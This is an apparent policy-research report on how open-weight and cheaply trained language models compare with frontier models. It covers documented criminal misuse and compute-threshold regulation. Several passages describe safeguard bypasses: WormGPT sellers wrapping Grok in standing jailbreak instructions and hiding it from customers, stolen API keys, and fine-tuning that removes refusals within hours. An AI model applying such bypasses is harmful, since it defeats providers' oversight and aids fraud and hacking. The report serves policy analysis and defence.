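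The result depends on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the benchmark scores. It used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap widely. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months. That agrees with CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, which rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 of June 2026 as similar overall to GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

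Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on one gaming GPU lag behind the best models of any kind by drawing a trend line through each group and measuring the average time between the lines. The lag was about seven months on two exams, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 12 months on LMArena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

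This estimate is more than a year old, but newer results fit it. By Qwen's figures, Qwen3.8-27B nearly matches Claude Opus 4.6, released six months before it, on GPQA Diamond (89.2% against 91.3%) and slightly beats it on a set of programming-contest problems. It scores well below Opus on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields (30.8% against 40.0%). The model card also shows it ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software (61.7% against 53.4%), but that comparison isn't fair because the Qwen team ran its own model on a version with the faulty tasks corrected and took the Opus score from Anthropic.

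### What the lag leaves out

Two models with the same overall score can differ widely in what they are good at. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5, at its medium setting, on the company's combined index in April, eight months after GPT-5 came out. It was better than GPT-5 at working as an agent, but it scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test of factual knowledge that also measures how well models avoid making things up. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Facts take up parameters, and longer reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored. A model on a home computer may therefore solve a logic problem but get an obscure date wrong unless it can look it up.

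Index scores also change meaning when the index is revised. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model came within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B now scores 20, because Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of the index. This undermines claims such as the one in Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* that the intelligence of models on a 128 GB laptop doubles every 10.7 months. The best such model rose from 10 points to more than 46 between May 2024 and May 2026, a large gain on unchanged hardware, but a score of 20 on such an index does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 10.

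Published tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their most capable models, and these estimates of the frontier leave out models that outsiders can't test.

Open-weight models can lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps in sequence, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also warns that the earlier lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview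 and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large jumps in cybersecurity.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

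## What people who misuse language models use

An offender can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, rent a model under false pretences, steal a paying customer's access, or train a model from scratch. Cheap training adds to the danger only if offenders have a reason to prefer it to downloading, renting or stealing. None of the documented cases below involves harm from a language model that an individual pretrained.

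### Chatbots sold to criminals

In the summer of 2023, a chatbot called WormGPT went on sale on a hackers' forum as an AI tool without the usual restrictions. It cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025). TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* identifies its maker as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. He used GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters that EleutherAI had released two years earlier, instead of pretraining his own. Pretraining a model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would cost about $11,000 even at the November 2026 price, roughly the revenue from a hundred monthly subscriptions.

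One of WormGPT's creators soon shut it down, but other sellers took over the name. CyberScoop describes such products as usually "cobbled together" from open-source models and other tools. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks published an analysis of two of them. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* dates their first advertisements to October 2024 and February 2025. The older one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The newer one used Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* quotes the researchers calling it "a wrapper on top of Grok". Its seller had added standing instructions to get around Grok's safeguards. When the researchers questioned the chatbot, its answers revealed that it used Grok.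 After this became public, the seller added further instructions to hide it from customers, according to TechRadar's *Watch out AI fans*.

xAI could stop its seller by closing the account, but Mistral AI has no such hold over a downloaded copy of Mixtral.

The seller of another product, Xanthorox, advertised it as a custom model, a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the seller had actually used open-source tools to connect several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. Customers who paid for privacy were therefore sending their requests to commercial providers. Google disabled the accounts it found behind the service.

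Some sellers also advertise a well-known model but supply a different one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to another model. The group's software also stole the customers' Claude logins for resale.

### Rented, stolen and downloaded models

OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. It found that offenders tended to add AI to their existing methods, and that more of them were using several models. The table gives some cases from Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 reports.

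| Offender | Purpose | Language model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam network, very likely in Cambodia | Fake dating service | OpenAI's models | Own accounts |
| Two groups, probably in China | Covert political posts | ChatGPT | Own accounts, with their location hidden |
| Chinese app studio | Fake partners on more than 20 dating apps | Claude and other companies' models | Resellers |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Break-ins at political organizations | Claude | Stolen keys |
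| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Phone surveillance | Claude to write the software, local models to run it | Subscription, then own computers |
| User linked to Chinese police | Campaigns against critics | ChatGPT for editing, reportedly DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 for other work | Own account, then own computers |

The stolen keys are the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model. They give a thief free computing time and make the thief's activity look like the customer's. The hacktivist, working alone, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

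Another offender, a Russian speaker who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. This offender tried more than a dozen ways to get access, and all of them failed. A related campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The offender could not have afforded to train an equivalent model. One earlier theft was meant to bring in $1.5 to $2.5 million, which would pay for about one training run of a 67-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, by the estimates in the first section.

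In the Malian case, the consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number, without asking its users for a court order. Anthropic banned him, which ended Claude's part in the design work, but the ban couldn't stop the finished system because it ran on local models, which were presumably open-weight downloads.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar limit. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to another of the user's reports, police teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, though OpenAI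 couldn't confirm this. The campaign achieved little. The most-viewed meme OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

Offenders who could download a model don't always do so. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers the two groups in the table that wrote political posts. Both got around OpenAI's block on users in China to use its models, although good Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI doesn't know why. Convenience is a plausible reason, and so is quality, since both groups wanted natural English and images.

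### How much skill offenders have

The largest count, by Anthropic staff, is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 80% had misused Claude Code, and 67% had sought help developing malware. Only 6.5% had used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

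Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise.

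Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. These figures fit that claim but don't test it cleanly. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and when an agent does most of the work, its skill is hard to separate from the user's. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample.

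The individual cases vary widely. Anthropic's 2026 report includes a Russian espionage group and two Chinese undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malware that requested code from Gemini and credits its makers with "a modicum of technical expertise". OpenAI reports that some workers in the Cambodian scam network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". All of them could benefit from a capable model without knowing how to train one.

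### Why the absence of private models proves little

AI companies mainly see what happens on their own services. The local models in Mali and China became known only because their users also relied on Claude or ChatGPT. An offender who used only a private model would leave no record with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Investigators may not be able to identify the model from the results of an attack either. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described code that criminals had for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, which made Google highly confident that an AI model had helped. Google didn't think the model was Gemini but did not name another.

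Suppose that if an offender had trained a harmful private model, the companies' reports would have a 5% chance of mentioning it. The lack of a mention then lowers the odds that such a model exists by only 5%. The 5% chance is invented, but if the real chance is also low, the lack of a mention is still weak evidence that no such model exists.

Criminal markets provide somewhat better evidence, because investigators can examine products that never touch their own company's services. A custom model is a selling point, as the advertisements for Xanthorox show, so sellers who could make a good one would have good reason to offer it. Google concludes from English- and Russian-language forums that offenders "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones. This evidence doesn't cover a group that keeps its model to itself. The best way to judge whether such a group would train a model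 is to compare what it would gain with what it would give up.

### What an offender would gain by training a model

Training a model from scratch gives someone no more privacy than downloading one. In both cases, no provider can read the prompts, close an account or alert the police, and running a downloaded model on a gaming PC leaves less of a trail than renting GPUs for a long training run. A model trained on an amateur's budget is also far less capable than a free one such as Qwen3.8-27B.

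A self-trained model also has no refusals unless its maker adds them. Refusals do hinder users. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists whose developer sent questions to more permissive models from other companies when Claude would refuse them. In another case, Anthropic's safeguards limited a researcher planning bird flu work to its weakest models, and the researcher used them for weeks. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm, but in both cases people dealt with the restrictions by using another existing model.

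Offenders who want no refusals can download a base model, which has had little or no training to refuse requests, or fine-tune a chat model to stop refusing. A home-trained model won't refuse requests either, but that helps little if the model is too weak to carry them out.

The free alternatives also keep improving and remain only months behind the frontier. Anthropic says part of this improvement comes from Claude. It accuses Alibaba of training Qwen models on Claude's answers, and attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the company. It also warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in the accusation, but if it is right, anyone who downloads a recent Qwen model gets some of Claude's ability without Anthropic's monitoring.

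A narrow specialist task is the best reason to train a model, and Anthropic's report contains an example. A small team, probably Russian freelancers, set out to build a swarm of attack drones. They wrote the software with Claude Code and rented a GPU to train a vision model on combat footage from Ukraine, so that it could tell enemy targets from friendly ones. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. The vision model was an image classifier, which needs far less training than a useful language model because it only has to sort pictures into categories. The design also included a small language model to control the drones' behavior, but Anthropic doesn't say where it came from.

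For specialist work with text, an existing model usually makes better use of the same data. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw offenders experiment with a collection of more than 85,000 past software vulnerabilities that Claude could consult while it examined code. This can help a model notice flaws it would otherwise miss, and it changes none of the parameters. If each case were 1,000 tokens long, the whole collection would come to 85 million tokens. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 4 million parameters, less than a quarter the size of the one Copes trained on children's stories. A model that small could pick up the style of a vulnerability report but could not analyze an unfamiliar program. (Specialist biological models are a separate case.)

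An offender loses least by using a self-trained model when the task is undemanding, such as writing short fake comments. A self-trained model of GPT-2's quality would be good enough, but GPT-2 itself is free. Better text also may not help much. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and it concluded that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more.

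Building a model could make more sense for an organization with millions of dollars and expert staff. An intelligence service that distrusted foreign models, for example, might pay for a private one of roughly Mirendil-Base's quality. It could do this without cheap training or a coding assistant, though agents would let it hire fewer specialists.

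## Training-compute thresholds and the debate over limiting access

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most powerful models without burdening a student who trains a story-writing model on a laptop need a way to tell the two kinds of model apart before training begins. The European Union and California both use training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. The amounts set in their laws cost far too much for anyone to reach by accident.

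### Three legal lines

The EU's AI Act uses two thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that a model above the threshold is "indicatively" general-purpose, which leaves room for exceptions. The Commission says the provider of such a model must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and inform companies that build the model into their products.

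The Act itself sets the higher threshold at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a model above this threshold poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as losing control of the model.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy it, and the most demanding duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

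The table shows how far some models people have built are from these thresholds. Operations are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, except that nanochat's figure comes from its log and Mirendil's is an upper estimate based on its budget.

| Model | Operations | EU, general-purpose (10²³) | EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | California (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copes's children's-story model | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10 million times below | 1 billion times below | 10 billion times below |
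| NanoColibri | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9,100 times below | 910,000 times below | 9 million times below |
| The $100 nanochat model | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2,600 times below | 260,000 times below | 2.6 million times below |
| The $800 nanochat model | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 230 times below | 23,000 times below | 230,000 times below |
| Vergnes's $998 model | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 67 times below | 6,700 times below | 67,000 times below |
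| SmolLM3 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2 times above | 50 times below | 500 times below |
| Mirendil-Base | Up to 5 × 10²⁴ | Up to 50 times above | At least 2 times below | At least 20 times below |

At the $100 model's price per operation, reaching the first threshold, 10²³ operations, would cost roughly $250,000. Reaching the second, 10²⁵, would cost $25 million, and reaching California's, 10²⁶, would cost $250 million. Vergnes got almost four times as many operations per dollar, so a careful builder might reach 10²³ for about $67,000. A small business or a rich hobbyist could afford that, but on the eight H100s that nanochat uses, pretraining would take ten months. Reaching 10²⁵ on the same hardware would take 83 years.

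A model's parameter count is a poor guide to whether its training compute exceeds a threshold. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission's guidelines list eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. A builder who follows the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would reach 10²³ operations only with a model of about 29 billion parameters. A 600-million-parameter model reaches the same level if it is trained on 28 trillion tokens, which amateurs can't afford to do, though companies do it.

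None of the three thresholds limits how large a model people may train, provided they then complete the required paperwork. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, argues that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. The EU's duties apply to those who put a model on the market, so they don't cover someone who secretly trains a model to commit crimes with it. Such a person would be unlikely to file the documentation anyway.

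### A modified model stays below the line

Most people who want a capable model adapt an existing one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties under the EU rule only if their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

Almost no individual will ever come close to the limit of one third of the original model's training compute. Training Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that would cost about $3 million. The Stanford team fine-tuned that model into s1 using about seven H100-hours, or 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is about 1/150,000 of the limit.

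The Commission's spokesperson defended the rule by pointing out that it spares thousands of businesses that make small changes. But the effect of fine-tuning on safety has little to do with the amount of compute, since a few hours are enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The easiest way to obtain a capable model without safeguards therefore stays far below any compute threshold, and any protection depends on whether the original developer releases the parameters.

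### Why a fixed number drifts

A threshold in operations stands in for a level of capability, and better methods keep lowering the number of operations that a given level takes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They first used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

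capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability shrank each year by a factor of

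e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain because it rests on three values of k. The smallest, from Llama 3.1, would put the rate at 20-fold a year instead of four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that value but found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a much slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, at which the same tenfold drop would take four and a half years. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, still concludes that a fixed threshold will eventually miss powerful new models while flagging weaker old ones.

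Individuals may also benefit less than large companies from gains in training efficiency. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell more than 1,000-fold in seven years, from $43,000 to $40. Cheaper arithmetic accounts for about a factor of six, and software, algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of roughly 180, or a little more than twofold a year. Some of that came from running the chips closer to their full speed, which lowers the cost without reducing the number of operations. One possible reason individuals would gain less is that many improvements work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If real improvements behave this way, a sixfold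 gain at the frontier could be much smaller for somebody with $100.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and notes that the count includes reinforcement learning.

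This exposes a gap in California's SB 53. A company that has trained one model above 10²⁶ remains a frontier developer permanently, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, and most of the year's Claude models didn't meet the law's definition of one. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of California's, so it would still cover any of those models trained above that level. SB 53 allows for this problem by requiring the California Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition. The governor's office also announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

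### Lowering the line, or measuring something else

Lowering the threshold has drawbacks too. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted would set it at 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in October that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he also argued the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models.

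Kaplan's disclosure, made four days after Sacks repeated his warning, undercuts the factor of 100, because some models that advanced the frontier were less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks's worry about startups is better founded. Mirendil has about 20 people, its first model may have used half of 10²⁵ operations, and the two larger ones it had in training by October will probably cross that line. Whether to exempt Mirendil or watch it depends on what its models can do, which the number of operations doesn't measure. California's revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even if their models are dangerous.

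OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which would automatically account for better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything reinforcement learning adds. In his examples, reported by Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

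Anthropic would rather test the finished model for its general abilities and for whether it can evade monitoring, and also measure how much of the work on new systems AI does. These tests come closer to measuring what people fear. But they need a trained model and a skilled tester, so compute will probably remain the first filter for choosing which models to test.

### Efficiency helps the leaders too

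Individuals may not catch up with companies even if the price of a given capability keeps falling. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Greater efficiency lets more people afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), but it also gives everyone a better model for the same money, including those with the most money (the performance effect).

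If training becomes six times as efficient, a person with $100 can train a model that used to cost $600, and a company with $100 million can train one that used to cost $600 million. The company still has a million times as much effective compute. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, the model that costs $100 million now would come within the person's reach in a little under eight years, or sooner if chips also get cheaper. At the slower rate at which the cost of matching GPT-2 fell, it would take about 14 years. In either case, the company will have moved on to more capable models by then.

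Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors will usually reach a dangerous capability first. They want those investors to test for it and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before others have it. On this view, a compute threshold at the frontier is useful as an early warning, even though it can't keep a capability from spreading for long.

The argument is sound about compute but less certain about capability. If extra compute improves performance on a task by less and less, people with smaller compute budgets catch up on that task even though the ratio of budgets stays the same, as has happened with school mathematics.

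A lasting lead doesn't always protect anyone, either. If a software company has a better model than its attackers, it can find and repair flaws before they do. But a laboratory's better model doesn't protect a city from an engineered virus unless someone has used the model to prepare a vaccine or detect the outbreak. For harms like this, how capable an attacker is matters more than how far they are behind the leader, so the access effect alone is enough to cause harm.

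### Biological models

Language models for DNA and proteins are the clearest case in which legal compute thresholds may be set at the wrong level. They are trained with much the same methods as chatbots, but on genetic sequences, many of which are free to download. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

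Even the lower figure would not have covered Evo, a notable model that the Arc Institute and Stanford released in 2024. Evo has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA, mostly from microbes. That works out to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $32,000 at nanochat's price. Its successor, Evo 2, took more than 100 times as much compute. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

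These viruses are harmless to people, and Evo's makers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Fine-tuning may undo some of the effect of such exclusions. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that it restored some of the capability Evo 2 lacked because of the missing data, though on one important test the fine-tuned model did only slightly better than guessing.

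Today's laws would probably not apply to such models, whatever their size. The EU's guidelines cover models that generate language, images or video, and a DNA sequence is none of these. California's law covers models designed for "generality of output".

The claim that a home-trained model can't do anything dangerous is weaker for biology than for chatbots, because the data is public, general-purpose models are less suited to the task, and a well-off individual could afford the compute. But making a virus takes more than a designed sequence. King and colleagues were experts with a laboratory, and they had to choose among the model's designs, have the DNA made and grow the results. Training a copy of Evo at home would add little too, since anyone can download it. Checks by companies that make DNA to order, and restrictions on the few most sensitive datasets, seem likely to achieve more than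 a lower compute threshold, which an amateur could reach without reporting it.

### Training over the internet

A compute threshold is easiest to enforce when a large training run needs a large data center, because such buildings are hard to hide. For years, large runs did need one, because their chips had to exchange gradients at every step over very fast connections. Douillard and colleagues loosened this requirement in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps, then the groups average their parameter changes and continue from the result. The final model is about as good as one trained with exchanges at every step.

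Prime Intellect, which later ran the speedrun tests on coding agents, used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The training run used a trillion tokens and up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. It took about 6 × 10²² operations, just under the EU's first threshold.

Thousands of hobbyists might have enough computing power between them to go further, but their machines have too little memory for DiLoCo. An RTX 4090 gaming GPU might manage 4 × 10¹³ operations a second at a quarter of its peak speed. At that rate, 10²³ operations in 100 days would take nearly 300 of them, and 10²⁵ would take about 29,000. Plenty of gamers own one. But every group in DiLoCo has to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, INTELLECT-1 needs 160 GB, which fits on a machine with eight H100s but not on a gaming PC. A model matched to 10²⁵ operations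 would have about 290 billion parameters and need 4.6 TB, or 58 H100s at every site. Other methods split one model across many small machines, but they send far more data over the internet.

Pooling therefore helps an organization with several medium-sized sites much more than a crowd of individuals. The volunteers behind NanoColibri avoided the problem by taking turns, so having more people didn't make the training faster. The laws count operations wherever they happen, so splitting a run doesn't change its legal status. It does make the run harder for an inspector to find, which matters most for proposals that depend on inspection.

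### The case for limiting access

The best-known case for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. Schmidt was also among those who recommended the 10²⁶ threshold, according to the Reason Foundation. The paper compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments don't counter through defense alone. An attacker with a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everybody, and a vaccine that arrives a year late is too late for many people. If a model could give an ordinary person an expert's help with such a weapon, society might not get a second chance to adapt.

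They propose to keep that help out of the wrong hands at a few points where control is still practical. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons, and prevent smuggling. Chips are practical to control because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. Companies would guard their models' parameters against theft and build safeguards against misuse into the models.

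Cheap small models give this argument some support. They show that the code and knowledge have already spread and that a coding agent can fill many of the remaining gaps, so a policy that relied on keeping the methods secret would fail. Small builders still lack the compute for large models. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would require renting about 9 million H100-hours, which a cloud company would notice. The company could not distinguish a $100 training run from other jobs that take a few hours, but the plan does not require it to detect runs that small.

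Training a GPT-2-class model for $40 shows how far the price of a 2019 capability has fallen, but not that dangerous models are about to become cheap. A policy aimed at much stronger models can leave such projects unrestricted.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, wants far stricter limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold. Countries would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ and leave smaller ones alone. The treaty would also put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under supervision. At the speed Hugging Face measured, the largest unsupervised cluster, 16 H100s, could perform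 10²² operations in 23 days but would need more than six years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

Nearly all the amateur projects would remain unrestricted under these rules. The $100 chatbot used 1/260 of the training compute at which monitoring would begin, and Vergnes's model used one-seventh. SmolLM3 would need monitoring, and Mirendil-Base would probably be illegal.

But a hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s, linked by a method like DiLoCo, could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. Better algorithms would also make the permitted runs more capable every year. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research into both distributed training and more efficient algorithms. The freedom of small builders becomes a problem for the treaty because some of that research happens on very small models. The optimizer Muon, for example, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun contest. The treaty would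 have to either let the contest improve efficiency or police people whose whole experiment costs less than a dollar.

Kaplan's figures worried supporters of such agreements. backslashN called them "really bad news" for proposals that rely on verifying compute, citing Plan A, which would let algorithmic advances become public because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that whether this is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. At nanochat's cost per operation, that would be $250 million, which is hard to hide. His estimate rests on several guesses about training that Anthropic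 hasn't confirmed.

### The case for adapting in time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that controls of this kind have to become more intrusive every year. If a government banned everyone from having a model that costs $25 million to train, and efficiency improved sixfold a year, training the same model would cost about $116,000 after three years and $3,200 after five. To keep it out of reach, the government would have to move from watching a few large companies to watching small businesses, and eventually anyone with a good computer.

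Toner instead proposes that society build defenses during what she calls adaptation buffers, the periods between when only a few companies have a new capability and when it becomes cheap and common. For biology, these defenses might include screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that nonproliferation is enforceable, and they think attempting it would do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and making everyone depend on the same few models, so that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, and one of their examples is phishing. A model asked for a persuasive business email can't detect whether the email is part of a fraud. Defenses work better in mail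 filters and browsers, which can identify the suspicious link and the stolen password regardless of which model wrote the text.

The falling price of small models is good evidence for one part of this case. Karpathy's leaderboard shows how quickly a training recipe improves when anyone can work on it. Training a model with GPT-2's abilities now costs $40, so a rule reserving those abilities for approved users would have to block training runs at that price.

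The time it takes for retraining to become cheap is poor evidence of how long a buffer lasts. That depends on the fastest route by which a capability spreads, and cheap retraining has been the slowest. GPT-2 was free to download within nine months, but seven years passed before an individual could train its equal for $40. For recent models, free downloads have lagged the frontier by four months to a year. In that time, a software company can repair many flaws, but a public health agency can't build a monitoring network, and a legislature would struggle to pass a law.

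Adaptation may therefore depend partly on policies that its supporters distrust. If a developer delays releasing a model's parameters, or protects them from theft, everyone else has more time to prepare, and neither measure requires surveillance of people who train small models at home. The amount of extra time depends on what other companies release.
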